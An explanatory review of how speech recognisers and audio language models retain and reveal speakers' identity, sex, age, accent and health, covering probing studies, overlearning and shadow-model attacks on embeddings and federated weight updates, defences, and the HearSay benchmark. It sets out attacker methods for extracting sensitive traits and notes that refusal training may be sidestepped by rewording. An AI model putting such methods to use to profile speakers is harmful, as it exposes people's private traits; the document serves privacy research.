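# Unintended identification capabilities in speech and language systems

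## What it means for a model to identify people without being built to

Speech and language systems are AI models that transcribe speech, answer questions or hold a conversation. Many of them also pick up information about the person speaking or writing, such as their identity, age, origin and health. Such an ability is an unintended identification capability if it was not part of the developer's purpose in building the model.

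When a patient dictates a message to a clinic through a phone app, the app may send the recording to a transcription service. The service needs only the words, but the patient's voice also holds clues to their identity, sex, approximate age and accent, and sometimes to illness. Background noise may reveal something about the room. Patients have much less control over this information than over their words. Bäckström (2023), in *Privacy in Speech Technology*, sorts the private information in speech by how long it lasts and how far the speaker controls it. Body characteristics are lasting and a state of health is temporary, but the speaker controls neither. A typed message doesn't include the writer's voice, but their habits of wording can also identify them.

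Bäckström calls the content a message needs to fulfil its purpose *target information* and everything else in it *side information*. The division depends on the task. For a system that screens voices for disease, the speaker's health is target information and the words are side information.

### Who someone is and what someone is like

Identification links a recording or text to a particular person. Attribute inference works out a trait, such as age or origin, without needing to know whose it is. An insurer that already knows who is calling could harm the caller without identifying anyone, by listening for signs of depression and raising the premium. Someone could also match a voice on a work platform to one on a dating app and learn that both belong to the same person, without inferring any trait. Bäckström's survey covers both threats.

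A model can put a name to a voice only if it has had that voice and name together, either in its training data or in a reference recording that someone supplies. To guess a speaker's age, it needs only patterns that hold across many speakers, so it can do this for someone who has never been recorded before.

In practice, the line between identifying someone and learning something about them is not sharp. Bäckström notes that any lasting trait can help to identify a person. A passing mood can't do so alone, though a tendency to certain moods might contribute. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) draws on earlier privacy research, which found that demographic facts can single out many people even after all names are removed. A match can also be informative without being right. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) points out that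 a fairly good match supports the guess that this is the speaker, even if someone else in the database matches better. Legal definitions of biometric data make these distinctions differently.

### How machines handle a voice

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, an ASR model that OpenAI released in 2022, does this. The software cuts the audio into 30-second pieces and measures, every 10 milliseconds, how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands. The network's encoder turns these measurements into lists of numbers. Its decoder uses those lists to write the transcript one fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from the sound and the text so far.

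Such a list of numbers is called an embedding. Its meaning comes from how close it is to other embeddings, which training determines, and no single number in it has to mean anything by itself. Training for transcription should place two people's recordings of "seven" near each other, while training to tell speakers apart should place one person's "seven" near the same person's "goodbye".

Automatic speaker verification (ASV) uses speaker embeddings to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which the system averages the embeddings of several known recordings into one vector for the speaker. It then computes the cosine similarity between that vector and the embedding of a new recording, which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. If the score is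 above a chosen threshold, the system declares a match. Two related tasks are speaker recognition, which picks the speaker from a set of candidates, and diarisation, which divides a conversation by speaker but may not name them.

A verification system can go wrong by matching two different people (a false match) or by failing to match two recordings of one person (a miss). A stricter threshold gives fewer false matches and more misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold θ* where the two rates meet. In the notation of *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), which calls false matches "false alarms":

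EER = P_fa(θ*) = P_miss(θ*)

P_fa is the number of false matches divided by the number of different-speaker pairs, and P_miss is the number of misses divided by the number of same-speaker pairs.

Suppose a tester has 100 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs. At a lax threshold, the system wrongly accepts 12 of the different-speaker pairs and misses 2 of the same-speaker pairs. At a strict threshold, it wrongly accepts 1 and misses 15. At some threshold in between, it makes 5 errors in each set, so the equal error rate (EER) is 5%. With real data the two rates may never be equal, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) takes the threshold where they are closest and averages them. The sets can also differ in size. The Attacker Challenge's evaluation data contain 997 same-speaker and 20,653 different-speaker trials, so an EER of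 5% there would mean about 50 misses and about 1,030 false matches.

An equal error rate (EER) of 50% is chance. If the scores were unrelated to who was speaking, any threshold would accept the same share of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. A threshold that accepted 30% of pairs would produce 30% false matches and 70% misses, and the two rates would be equal only at 50%. A bank that checks its customers' voices wants a low EER, but a person who wants to stay anonymous wants a high one, because the errors are then made by the attacker, meaning anyone who tries to recognise speakers against their wishes. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) warns that the EER "does not provide a full picture". It is an average over many pairs, so it doesn't show how exposed any one speaker is.

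### Cascaded and end-to-end systems

Engineers have two basic ways to combine hearing with language in a voice assistant. A cascaded system runs automatic speech recognition (ASR) first and passes only the transcript to a language model. An end-to-end system feeds embeddings of the sound directly into the language model, which makes it an audio language model. *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes one that connects Whisper's encoder, adjusted to give roughly one embedding for every 40 milliseconds of sound, to a 7.7-billion-parameter language model. According to *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), early versions of Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's voice mode were cascades, and many later models are end-to-end.

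Whether a system uses a cascade determines what reaches its language model. In a cascade, a clinic's language model would receive a transcript of a patient describing a sore throat, but not the sound of the patient's hoarse voice. It could still guess the patient's identity from the wording. The transcription model still processes the entire recording, so a cascade withholds the voice only from the language model.

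Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines a measure of what transcription throws away, the *acoustic surplus*:

ΔI_Y = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

The surplus is the mutual information between the audio and whatever one wants to predict, beyond what the transcript provides. It measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty once the words are known. For the topic of a news story the surplus is close to zero, because the words suffice. It is larger for sarcasm, and it should usually be large for a speaker's identity or age, since people seldom state either. Billa hypothesizes that wherever the surplus is near zero, an end-to-end model should give the same answers, including the same mistakes, as a cascade built on the same language model. Using a similar idea, he and colleagues conclude that an assistant that carries out spoken commands may need only the transcript, whereas a pronunciation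 tutor needs the audio.

Current products mix the designs. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes a chained pipeline with separate speech and text stages, and a single model that interprets audio, reasons and replies in speech. In a third option, GPT-Live, a voice model handles the conversation while a separate backend reasons and uses tools. Anyone assessing such a hybrid system has to check which parts receive the audio.

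### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model knows who is speaking" can mean that the model's representations contain the speaker's identity, that someone with access can extract it, that the model states it when asked, or that the model acts on it without being asked. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Researchers test whether a model's internal representations contain a piece of information by training a small classifier, called a probe, on them. To find out whether a transcription model holds the speaker's sex, they run labelled recordings through it, save the embeddings from one layer, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with this method. A powerful probe may memorise its training examples instead of finding anything in the embeddings. One check is to train the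 same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its score from the score on the real ones. Another is to probe a copy of the network with random weights, since even an untrained network can pass on much of the information in its input. Passing these checks still doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never access.

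*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) describes two ways an attacker can extract sensitive traits that a model was not trained to predict. For the first, suppose a phone computes an embedding and, to protect privacy, sends it to a server in place of the original data. An attacker who sees the embedding and can run the same encoder collects other people's data with known traits, encodes it, and trains a classifier to predict the traits from the resulting embeddings. The attacker then applies this classifier, technically a probe, to the victim's embedding. In the second, an attacker who has the model itself attaches a new classifier to one of its layers and retrains the combination on a small labelled dataset until it predicts the trait directly.

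Whether information can be extracted from a model depends on who is trying to extract it. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) distinguishes full access to a model's internals from access to the scores it assigns to possible next words. Many commercial interfaces reveal the top 20 scores, but most users get only the finished text. Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) defines the task partly by what the attacker knows, including any speech the victim released earlier.

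A user needs no technical skill to identify a speaker if the model answers when asked who is speaking. A tester then has to rule out that the model guessed luckily or identified the speaker from the words rather than the voice. Before He and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to name speakers, they removed every clip whose speaker it could identify from the transcript alone. A refusal is harder to interpret than an answer, because the model may lack the information or may have it and decline to give it.

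A model can also act on a speaker's voice without being asked about it, which He and colleagues call "implicit use". In one of their tests, 43 synthetic voices (20 male and 23 female) claim in identical words to be a great construction worker, and the model must decide whether to recommend each speaker for promotion. Because the words are the same, a difference in recommendation rates between male and female voices that is too large to be chance can come only from the sound. A model could use a speaker's sex in its decisions even if it refuses to state what that sex is.

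Another way to test whether a model uses information is to intervene inside the model. Billa applies LEACE, which deletes the directions in the embeddings that would let a linear probe predict some property, and then checks whether the model's answers get worse. Deleting random directions serves as a control. Billa mainly targets the transcript inside the model, but the same reasoning applies to the speaker's traits. If erasing age from the embeddings changes the answers, and erasing random directions doesn't, the model was using age.

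### Three senses of "unintended"

Sometimes a model develops an ability that nobody trained it for. Song and Shmatikov call this *overlearning*, meaning that a model with a simple objective learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of that objective. In their example, a model trained to classify faces by gender also learns to distinguish races. The equivalent in speech would be a transcription model that encodes the speaker's age even though its training data pair audio only with words.

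In other cases, the training data already included labels identifying people. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, many of which included the speaker's name. During development, Whisper models tended to add names to their own transcripts. These guesses were plausible but almost always wrong, because 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal the speaker's name. The developers removed this behavior by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker labels. Richer data could also teach a model to identify speakers correctly. According to He and colleagues, GPT-4o likely learned to link voices with identities from multimedia material in which the two occur together.

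A developer may also know about the ability and try to suppress it. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice. In such cases, "unintended" describes what the company wants its product to do, and we can infer little from it about what the model has learned.

The remedy depends on how the model acquired the ability. A developer can remove names from transcripts or, as He and colleagues suggest, anonymise the voices in the training data. Removing these labels does not prevent overlearning, which happens without them. Refusal training may leave the ability intact, so a user who words the question differently could still use it.

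Some systems fall outside the term because they were built to recognise speakers. *SpeakerLLM* (2026) describes an audio language model trained to compare speakers and place them in one of ten age bands. OpenAI's *Speech to text* documents a transcription model that accepts short reference clips of up to four named people and labels their contributions to a meeting. Qwen-Audio is harder to place. Its more than 30 training tasks include speaker verification, age prediction and gender recognition, the last with 4,800 hours of audio. Chu and colleagues included those tasks on purpose, but their stated aim was a general understanding of audio. A company that builds a telephone hotline on such a model gets the ability to guess a caller's age without having sought it.

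## How speaker information survives inside transcription models

Developers train a transcription model by comparing its output with the correct text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that the errors shrink. Nothing in this procedure penalises the model for keeping information about the speaker. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, trained a typical recogniser, in which one encoder feeds two decoders that each spell out the words. The quantity that training minimises, called the loss, is a weighted average of the two decoders' errors:

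L_asr = λL_c + (1 − λ)L_a

Neither term of the training objective includes the speaker's identity, but training the model to transcribe words still removed some of that information. Speaker verification had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.7% on the acoustic measurements that go into the encoder and 23.1% on the embeddings that come out. The higher rate is worse for an attacker but well below the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier choosing among 251 known speakers was right 93.1% of the time on the acoustic measurements and 46.3% of the time on the embeddings.

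Speaker information survives partly because the same parts of the sound carry both words and voice. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, rebuilt recordings to combine one person's pitch with another's spectral envelope, the broad pattern of strong and weak frequencies created by the shape of the throat and mouth. According to one verification system, the envelope alone preserved 79% of the similarity to the original speaker and pitch alone 26%. On a second system, the envelope also scored higher, but the gap was smaller, at 92% to 82%. The envelope also distinguishes an "ee" from an "ah", so a recogniser has to keep it until it has identified the vowel. Because a child and a large man produce different envelopes for the same vowel, the recogniser also has to allow for the voice. Some engineers supply information about the voice separately. The recogniser in Mdhaffar,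 Bonastre and colleagues (2021), *Retrieving Speaker Information from Personalized Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, receives an i-vector, a compact numerical description of the speaker, along with the sound.

It is less clear how much a modern recogniser gains from speaker information. Srivastava and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of recognisers trained either to encode the speaker or to ignore the speaker. Both methods improved transcription only slightly. If this holds for modern recognisers, training for transcription does little to strengthen or remove speaker information, so the encoder can retain it.

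### A message on its way through an encoder

The service in the earlier example might run the patient's dictated message about a sore throat through wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, two speech models from Meta. Both first learn from recordings without transcripts by predicting masked stretches of sound. A voice stays much the same throughout a recording, so information about it should help the models fill the gaps. After this stage, developers can train them further on transcripts. In each model, a small network turns the waveform into a sequence of embeddings, and 12 to 48 layers then recompute each embedding using the others. Whisper starts from frequency measurements instead of the waveform and has up to 32 encoder layers. Researchers usually average a layer's embeddings over the recording and train a probe on that average.

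A speaker's pitch is easiest to read in the early layers. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) probed 11 self-supervised speech models with recordings of 1,327 speakers, and pitch always peaked somewhere in the first few layers. Probes for the speaker's sex reached about 99% accuracy and stayed accurate at every depth. Identity was also strong early on. In the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model, the probe did best at the third layer, where it named the right speaker 84% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency with 20 Mandarin speakers. Probe accuracy for identity peaked at 97.5% to 99.5% between the first and fifth layers of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a small Whisper model, and was still 92% or more in the last layer. Much of this identity information also fits in a few dimensions.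 After they compressed the embeddings from Whisper's best layer to eight numbers each, a probe picked the right speaker 74.5% of the time, against 5% by chance.

Accent and age tend to be clearest in deeper layers. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, probed 24-layer versions of all three models with English recordings from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection, using different speakers for training and testing. In Whisper, sex was most readable at layer 9, age at 13 and accent at 17. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which weights every group equally and is 1 for a perfect probe. The best scores were 0.92 to 0.94 for sex, where chance is 0.50, and 0.54 to 0.70 for five accent groups, where chance is 0.19. For age, in five bands from teens to fifties, they were only 0.35 to 0.40, where chance is 0.20. A probe's output would therefore give some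 indication of the patient's age but would often be in the wrong decade.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, report a much better result for accent, with 97.0% accuracy at layer 22 of Whisper's large version. Their task was probably easier, because their four accents (New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African and Indian) differ a good deal, whereas Bourrel and colleagues' groups included both American and Canadian speakers. Such scores also rise if the same people appear in the training and test data, since the probe can then recognise the person instead of the accent. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), which probes many recognisers for sex and accent, warns of this for datasets without speaker labels. Signs of a speech disorder can survive to a similar depth. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026)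 reviews work in which Whisper's middle-to-late layers best separated stuttered from fluent speech.

How much speaker information the last layers hold depends largely on the final stage of training. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) probed single frames of about 25 milliseconds in a wav2vec 2.0 model that had never been trained on transcripts. Accuracy in identifying the speaker rose to 70% at layer 3, fell to 46% at layer 6 and rose again to 94.5% at layer 12, the last. In a version trained further on transcription, accuracy fell towards the last layer but stayed above the baseline in every layer. Zhou and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 probe, by contrast, did slightly worse at the last layer than at the first. The two results may be compatible, because with averaged recordings and only 20 speakers almost every layer scores near the maximum, which hides differences that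 single frames reveal. Chiu and colleagues also found that speaker information increased again in the deep layers of several larger models, so the common assumption that late layers contain only linguistic content is unsafe.

The sharpest separation between a speaker's identity and a broader trait, sex, comes from a model with no speech encoder. Google's Gemma-4-12B splits the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and feeds each through one simple projection into a 48-layer language model. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could identify the speaker 99.7% of the time at layer 6, 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at the last layer, where chance is 0.2%. The probe for the speaker's sex still scored 0.998 at the last layer. Someone who obtained only the final embeddings of the patient's message could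 therefore use such probes to learn that the patient is a woman, but not to identify her. A more powerful classifier might find identity where these linear probes failed. The recordings were also clean read speech, and the probe had to recognise only people whose voices were in its training data.

### From the encoder into a language model

An audio language model passes the encoder's embeddings on to later stages, and someone could read them at any of these. In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) trained a classifier on representations from different stages of such a pipeline, with a separate output for each demographic trait and for emotion. How much they could recover depended on the stage and the trait, as did how well they could suppress a chosen trait while leaving the rest. An audit of the encoder alone would therefore be a poor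 guide to the risk at later stages.

Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, measured how well speakers could be identified from the internal states of the language models in two systems that listen and talk at the same time. They trained a speaker-verification network on those states and tested it on recordings from the VoicePrivacy 2024 evaluation. For Moshi, the equal error rate (EER) was 6.4%, so the network was nearly always right. Moshi's encoder is a codec, which compresses sound so that a decoder can rebuild it, including the voice. For SALM-Duplex, whose encoder began as a transcription model, the EER was 28.5%. When the researchers gave SALM-Duplex an encoder trained to reconstruct speech, the EER fell to 11.2%.

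Kuzmin and colleagues conclude that pretraining on transcription gives partial protection, and the figure of 28.5% is close to what Srivastava and colleagues found in a quite different recogniser. But swapping the encoder changed the output from continuous embeddings to discrete codes, as well as changing the training objective. Protection increased with depth in SALM-Duplex, where the rate rose from 24.6% in the first layer to 32.1% in the last, but hardly at all in Moshi. Without protection, recordings became much easier to link to their speaker within the first few turns of conversation. Kuzmin and colleagues regard their attack as a lower bound on the leak, because stronger attackers exist.

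Information about speaking style, such as whispering or laughing, can also survive through to the last layer of the language model. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced style through three audio language models using sentences that the same people spoke in seven styles. They did not test identity or accent. Late in the encoder, probes identified the style correctly 82% to 85% of the time for speakers whose voices were not in the probe's training data, compared with 14% by chance. In Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, the projector that translates the encoder's embeddings for the language model rearranged them drastically, yet probe accuracy stayed at 78% to 81%. By the last layer of the language model, accuracy was still near 80% in Qwen2-Audio, 74% in Qwen2.5-Omni and about 60% in the third model, Chroma.

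A developer can extract this information by adding a small component to existing models. *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM* (2025) describes lightweight connectors that link a speech model (Whisper or WavLM) to a Llama language model. The combined system adds tags for age, sex and emotion to a transcript without changing the weights of either large model.

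### What weight updates give away

Speaker information can also leave a phone even when no recording or embedding does. In federated learning, a company sends a shared model to its users' devices, and each device trains its copy on the owner's speech. Only the changed weights go back to the company's server, which combines them to improve the shared model. Companies use this method to protect privacy, since the audio stays on the phone.

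Mdhaffar and colleagues showed that a speech recogniser's weights can reveal whose speech it was trained on. They trained a 13-layer recogniser on TED talks, then made personal copies by training it further on five minutes of one person's speech. An algorithm sorted the copies into two groups by their fifth-layer weights, without labels, and the groups matched the speakers' sex with a purity of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. (Putting everyone in one group would score about 0.72, because 553 of the 765 speakers were men.) To recognise individuals, they trained a network to turn one layer's weights into a speaker embedding. With the ninth layer, the equal error rate (EER) was 9.07%. Comparing the weights directly, without that network, gave an EER of about 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so an auditor who tried only the direct comparison would have concluded that the weights were safe.

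Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, extended the attack to age, accent, emotion and dysarthria, a difficulty controlling the speech muscles that conditions such as cerebral palsy can cause. Their attacker runs the server and follows the rules of federated learning. The attacker sees the shared model and the copy that the target has trained on a single utterance and sent back, but has no recording or transcript of the target's speech.

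To read the copy, the attacker first builds examples. They take public recordings of people whose traits are known and train the shared model on each one separately, which yields a collection of labelled "shadow models". They then summarise every model by the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each block of weights. For the small version of Whisper this reduces 244 million weights to 1,916 numbers. All copies start from the same weights, so differences between the summaries come from the speech. The attacker averages the summaries for each group c, for instance native and non-native speakers, to get z̄_c, and assigns the target's summary z_s to the nearest group:

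ĉ = argmin_c ‖z_s − z̄_c‖ / (‖z_s‖ · ‖z̄_c‖)

Al-Ali and colleagues used recordings of people reading the same English passage for the sex, age and accent tasks. Every task was a choice between two groups, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Trait inferred from the weights | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex: male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Age: 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
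| Accent: native or non-native | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria: present or absent | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Emotion: calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Emotion: happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Emotion: calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% |

The samples were small. The test for sex had 50 speakers, so 64% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the age test had 70 men in all. The dysarthria test had 15 speakers, eight of them with the condition, and was the only one in which people spoke different sentences. The attack succeeded on accent and age partly because the shadow models and targets had trained on identical words. Real users say different things, and the effect of their words on the weights could hide the effect of their accent.

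Sex is among the easiest traits to tell from a voice, so its low scores need explaining. Al-Ali and colleagues propose that traits leak when they are scarce in the model's initial training data, because unfamiliar speech causes larger errors, which change the weights more and in more distinctive ways. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were first trained on audiobooks read by native speakers of both sexes, so a Korean accent was new to the models but a man's or woman's voice was not.

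They tested this idea for accent. The attack on wav2vec 2.0 distinguished ten accents, each with at least 90% accuracy. After the researchers trained the shared model on 137 more recordings of those accents by other people, the attack scored no higher than 20% on any of them. Five accents missing from the extra training, including Japanese and Polish, remained easy to recognise. This is good evidence that, for accent, scarce training data causes the leak and that adding a modest amount of varied data can reduce it. It also means that protection is weakest for people whose speech is poorly represented in the training data.

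The explanation fits the other traits less well. Whisper had trained on far more varied audio than the two audiobook models, yet it leaked more information about dysarthria and emotion. Mdhaffar and colleagues had also been able to identify a speaker's sex almost perfectly from weights. They gave each copy five minutes of speech instead of one utterance, and kept a layer's full weights instead of four summary numbers per block. The poor result for sex may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a safe model.

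### Training the speaker out

If the loss contains no penalty for keeping the speaker's identity, an obvious remedy is to add one. Srivastava and colleagues imagined an encoder on the user's phone that sends only embeddings to the cloud, and they attached an adversary to it, a network that tries to name the speaker from those embeddings. The training objective becomes:

min over (θ_e, θ_c, θ_a), max over θ_s: L_asr − αL_spk

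L_spk is the adversary's error, θ_s is the adversary's weights, θ_e is the encoder's weights, and θ_c and θ_a are the weights of the two decoders. Training adjusts θ_s to reduce L_spk, and adjusts θ_e to keep transcription errors low and L_spk high. The number α sets how much hiding the speaker counts relative to getting the words right. At α = 0, the model is an ordinary recogniser.

At α = 2, the method reduced the classifier's accuracy in identifying the 251 known speakers from 46.3% to 2.5%, while the word error rate (WER) rose from 10.9% to 12.5%. But the researchers also trained a new verification system on the altered embeddings and tested it on 29 people the adversary had never encountered. Its equal error rate (EER) fell from 23.1% to 19.6%, which means that these people had become slightly easier to recognise.

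Srivastava and colleagues suggest several causes: the adversary was trained to classify speakers rather than compare them, its training data included too few people, and it may have been too small. Whatever the cause, the encoder had learned to defeat one classifier on one set of speakers, but another attacker could still use the speaker information it retained. A probe's failure to find information in a model is therefore weak evidence that the information has been removed.

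Researchers have since tried other ways to remove speaker information. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) returns to adversarial training to remove demographic traits from speaker embeddings, and checks the result with both linear and nonlinear probes. It also adds a bottleneck layer meant to isolate those traits. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that speaker identity and speech sounds occupy perpendicular directions in the embeddings, and they removed the speaker's directions while keeping the sounds. Shen and colleagues and Bourrel and colleagues both discuss this work.

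A cruder method is to replace each embedding with the nearest entry in a fixed list, as *Privacy-Preserving Speech Representation Learning using Vector Quantization* (2022) proposes and some voice anonymisers do. Longer lists kept more speaker information when Zhou and colleagues converted HuBERT's last layer into such codes. Using only how often each code occurred, they correctly recognised their 20 speakers 41% of the time with a list of 50 codes and 84% with 1,000. Kuzmin and colleagues instead anonymised speech as it entered the dialogue model SALM-Duplex. In the version with discrete codes, this raised the equal error rate (EER) from 11.2% to 41.0%, though the quality of the model's replies dropped.

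### Present but not necessarily used

An attacker who obtains the embeddings needs only a successful probe to infer a speaker's trait, whether or not the model's own output depends on that trait. That dependence matters where a system might treat people differently because of how they sound.

Bourrel and colleagues tested whether transcription depends on speaker information by altering that information inside the model. They found the direction in wav2vec 2.0's embeddings that separates male from female voices and, at one layer, shifted the embeddings of male speakers along it. At the next layer, the share of these recordings that a probe labelled female rose from 8% to 99.87%, but the word error rate (WER) barely changed, going from 36.76% to 36.88%. Across 22 such experiments, which also covered age and accent, the WER never fell by as much as 0.7 percentage points. The directions that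 probes detect seem to have little to do with how these models recognize words. However, the models might use speaker information in some form that a single fixed shift doesn't affect.

Shen and colleagues reached a similar view by reversing the usual probe. They predicted the embeddings from a list of known features, including speech sounds and the speaker's identity, then left out one feature at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. In the top layers of the wav2vec 2.0 version trained for transcription, leaving out the speaker made very little difference. Identity therefore accounted for little of what those layers represent, although an ordinary probe could still be used to identify the speaker there.

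Audio language models similarly encode more than their answers reveal. When Koduru and colleagues asked their three models to describe the speaker's tone, the answers matched the true style 20%, 23% and 54% of the time, compared with more than 80% for probes on the encoders. Some of the shortfall may come from sorting free descriptions into seven categories. But Qwen2-Audio's answers depended mostly on the words. It described "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. The answers from Qwen2.5-Omni, which was trained to produce speech as well as text, depended much more on the sound.

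The speaker's voice can also help a model with other tasks, such as translation. The English sentence "I am tired" doesn't indicate the speaker's sex, but its Italian translation usually does, because "tired" is *stanco* for a man and *stanca* for a woman. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, found that a speech translation model uses gender cues in the speaker's voice to choose between such forms.

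## What audio language models infer about age, health, origin and income

A probe needs access to a model's internals, but any user of an audio language model can ask it how old a speaker sounds. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how often 13 models answer such questions correctly. Its 22,064 clips cover eight attributes: sex, age, accent, weight, health, education, income and social stratum.

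Most of the clips come from public lectures. A software agent read each lecturer's official biography and public records, filled in a profile, and marked each entry as stated or deduced. The researchers discarded the deduced entries and had people check the rest against the source text. Because weight and health change over time, they took those labels from existing datasets. The weight labels came from a dataset with 345 speakers, and the health labels came from 1,452 recordings of coughs, laughs, sighs and similar sounds in another dataset.

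The prompt tells the model to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and judge by pitch, timbre and other qualities of the voice, ignoring the words. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then compares the answer with the label. Accuracy is the share of all clips answered correctly, so a refusal counts as an error.

### Which scores beat guessing

An accuracy of 45% would be well above chance for a choice among seven accents but below chance for a choice between two sexes. *HearSay* describes its classes as well balanced, and its worked examples show how many classes each attribute has. On that basis, guessing would score as follows.

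| Attribute | Classes | Guessing | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 models | Models above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% (MERaLiON) | 12 |
| Accent | 7 | 14.3% | 25.9% | 54.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 10 |
| Age | 4 | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% (MiniCPM-o 2.6) | 7 |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% (Phi-4 Multimodal) | 6 |
| Income | 3 | 33.3% | 25.9% | 61.2% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) | 4 |
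| Social stratum | 3 | 33.3% | 26.6% | 47.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3 |
| Education | 4 | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) | 1 |
| Health | 2 | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% (MERaLiON) | 0 |

The models recognise sex very well, and most can infer something from an accent. Their average score for age is only slightly above guessing. For income, social stratum and education, the average is below guessing, although a few models score high. Wang, Lin and colleagues report an overall margin over guessing of 46.4%, but that figure equals the best score for sex minus 50%, and no other attribute has a margin that large.

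No model in *HearSay* judged people's health better than chance (50%). The best score is still only 49.6% when refusals are excluded, so refusals don't explain the result. Qwen2-Audio, at least, could recognize the kinds of sounds in the clips. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it correctly named the type of sound, such as a cough or a sigh, 93.9% of the time on the dataset that supplied the clips, but in *HearSay* it judged the person's health correctly only 48.9% of the time. The clips contain no speech, so the result doesn't show whether a model could detect illness in a patient's dictated message.

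An earlier test did use patients' speech. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked four models which of six diseases a speaker had. Qwen2-Audio was right 48.8% of the time, almost exactly its score in *HearSay*, whereas guessing would have scored only 10.9% here. This looks like evidence that the model can detect illness from speech, but the researchers merged three separate collections of recordings, so the model may have used differences in microphones or speaking tasks that happened to correlate with particular diseases. The older Qwen-Audio scored 4.3% on the same test, well below guessing.

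### How far to trust the numbers

The table counts refusals as errors, so it understates what models that refuse more often can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 46% of the income questions and answered 35% of all of them correctly. It was therefore right on about 64% of the questions it answered, slightly better than Qwen3-Omni-Flash. By the same calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio was right on about 59% of the education questions it answered. These models may have answered only the easier clips, but their low scores are poor evidence that they lack the ability.

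The grading adds errors in both directions. The prompt doesn't list the possible classes, so a model can give a sensible answer that fits none of them. This may be why Phi-4 Multimodal scored 0.06% on education, far worse than guessing. The grader could also be lenient. Among the answers the paper presents as successes, "50-60 years old" counts as correct for one speaker labelled a senior adult and another labelled elderly, and "Master's or Doctorate" counts as correct for a speaker with a master's degree.

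Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested whether the words alone revealed the speakers' traits. When models received only the transcripts, even the best scores fell well below chance, and the researchers conclude that the information came from the voice. But a model that learns nothing from a transcript and guesses should score close to chance. A score far below chance suggests that the models refused or gave answers that fit no class, so the test can't rule out that the words helped when the models had the audio. Some of the models' explanations do mention words. In one, a model cited "vocabulary and sentence structure" as part of its reason for judging a speaker middle-class, despite the instruction to ignore content.

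The evidence is better for accent. When explaining their answers, models quoted "Stella", "slabs", "snack" and "Wednesday", which suggests that at least some of the speakers were reading the same standard passage. If so, those speakers' words could not have revealed where they came from.

A second check was to ask the questions with empty audio. For each question, the researchers calculated how often a model chose a given class without hearing anyone:

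blind bias rate for class c = blind answers in class c / all blind answers

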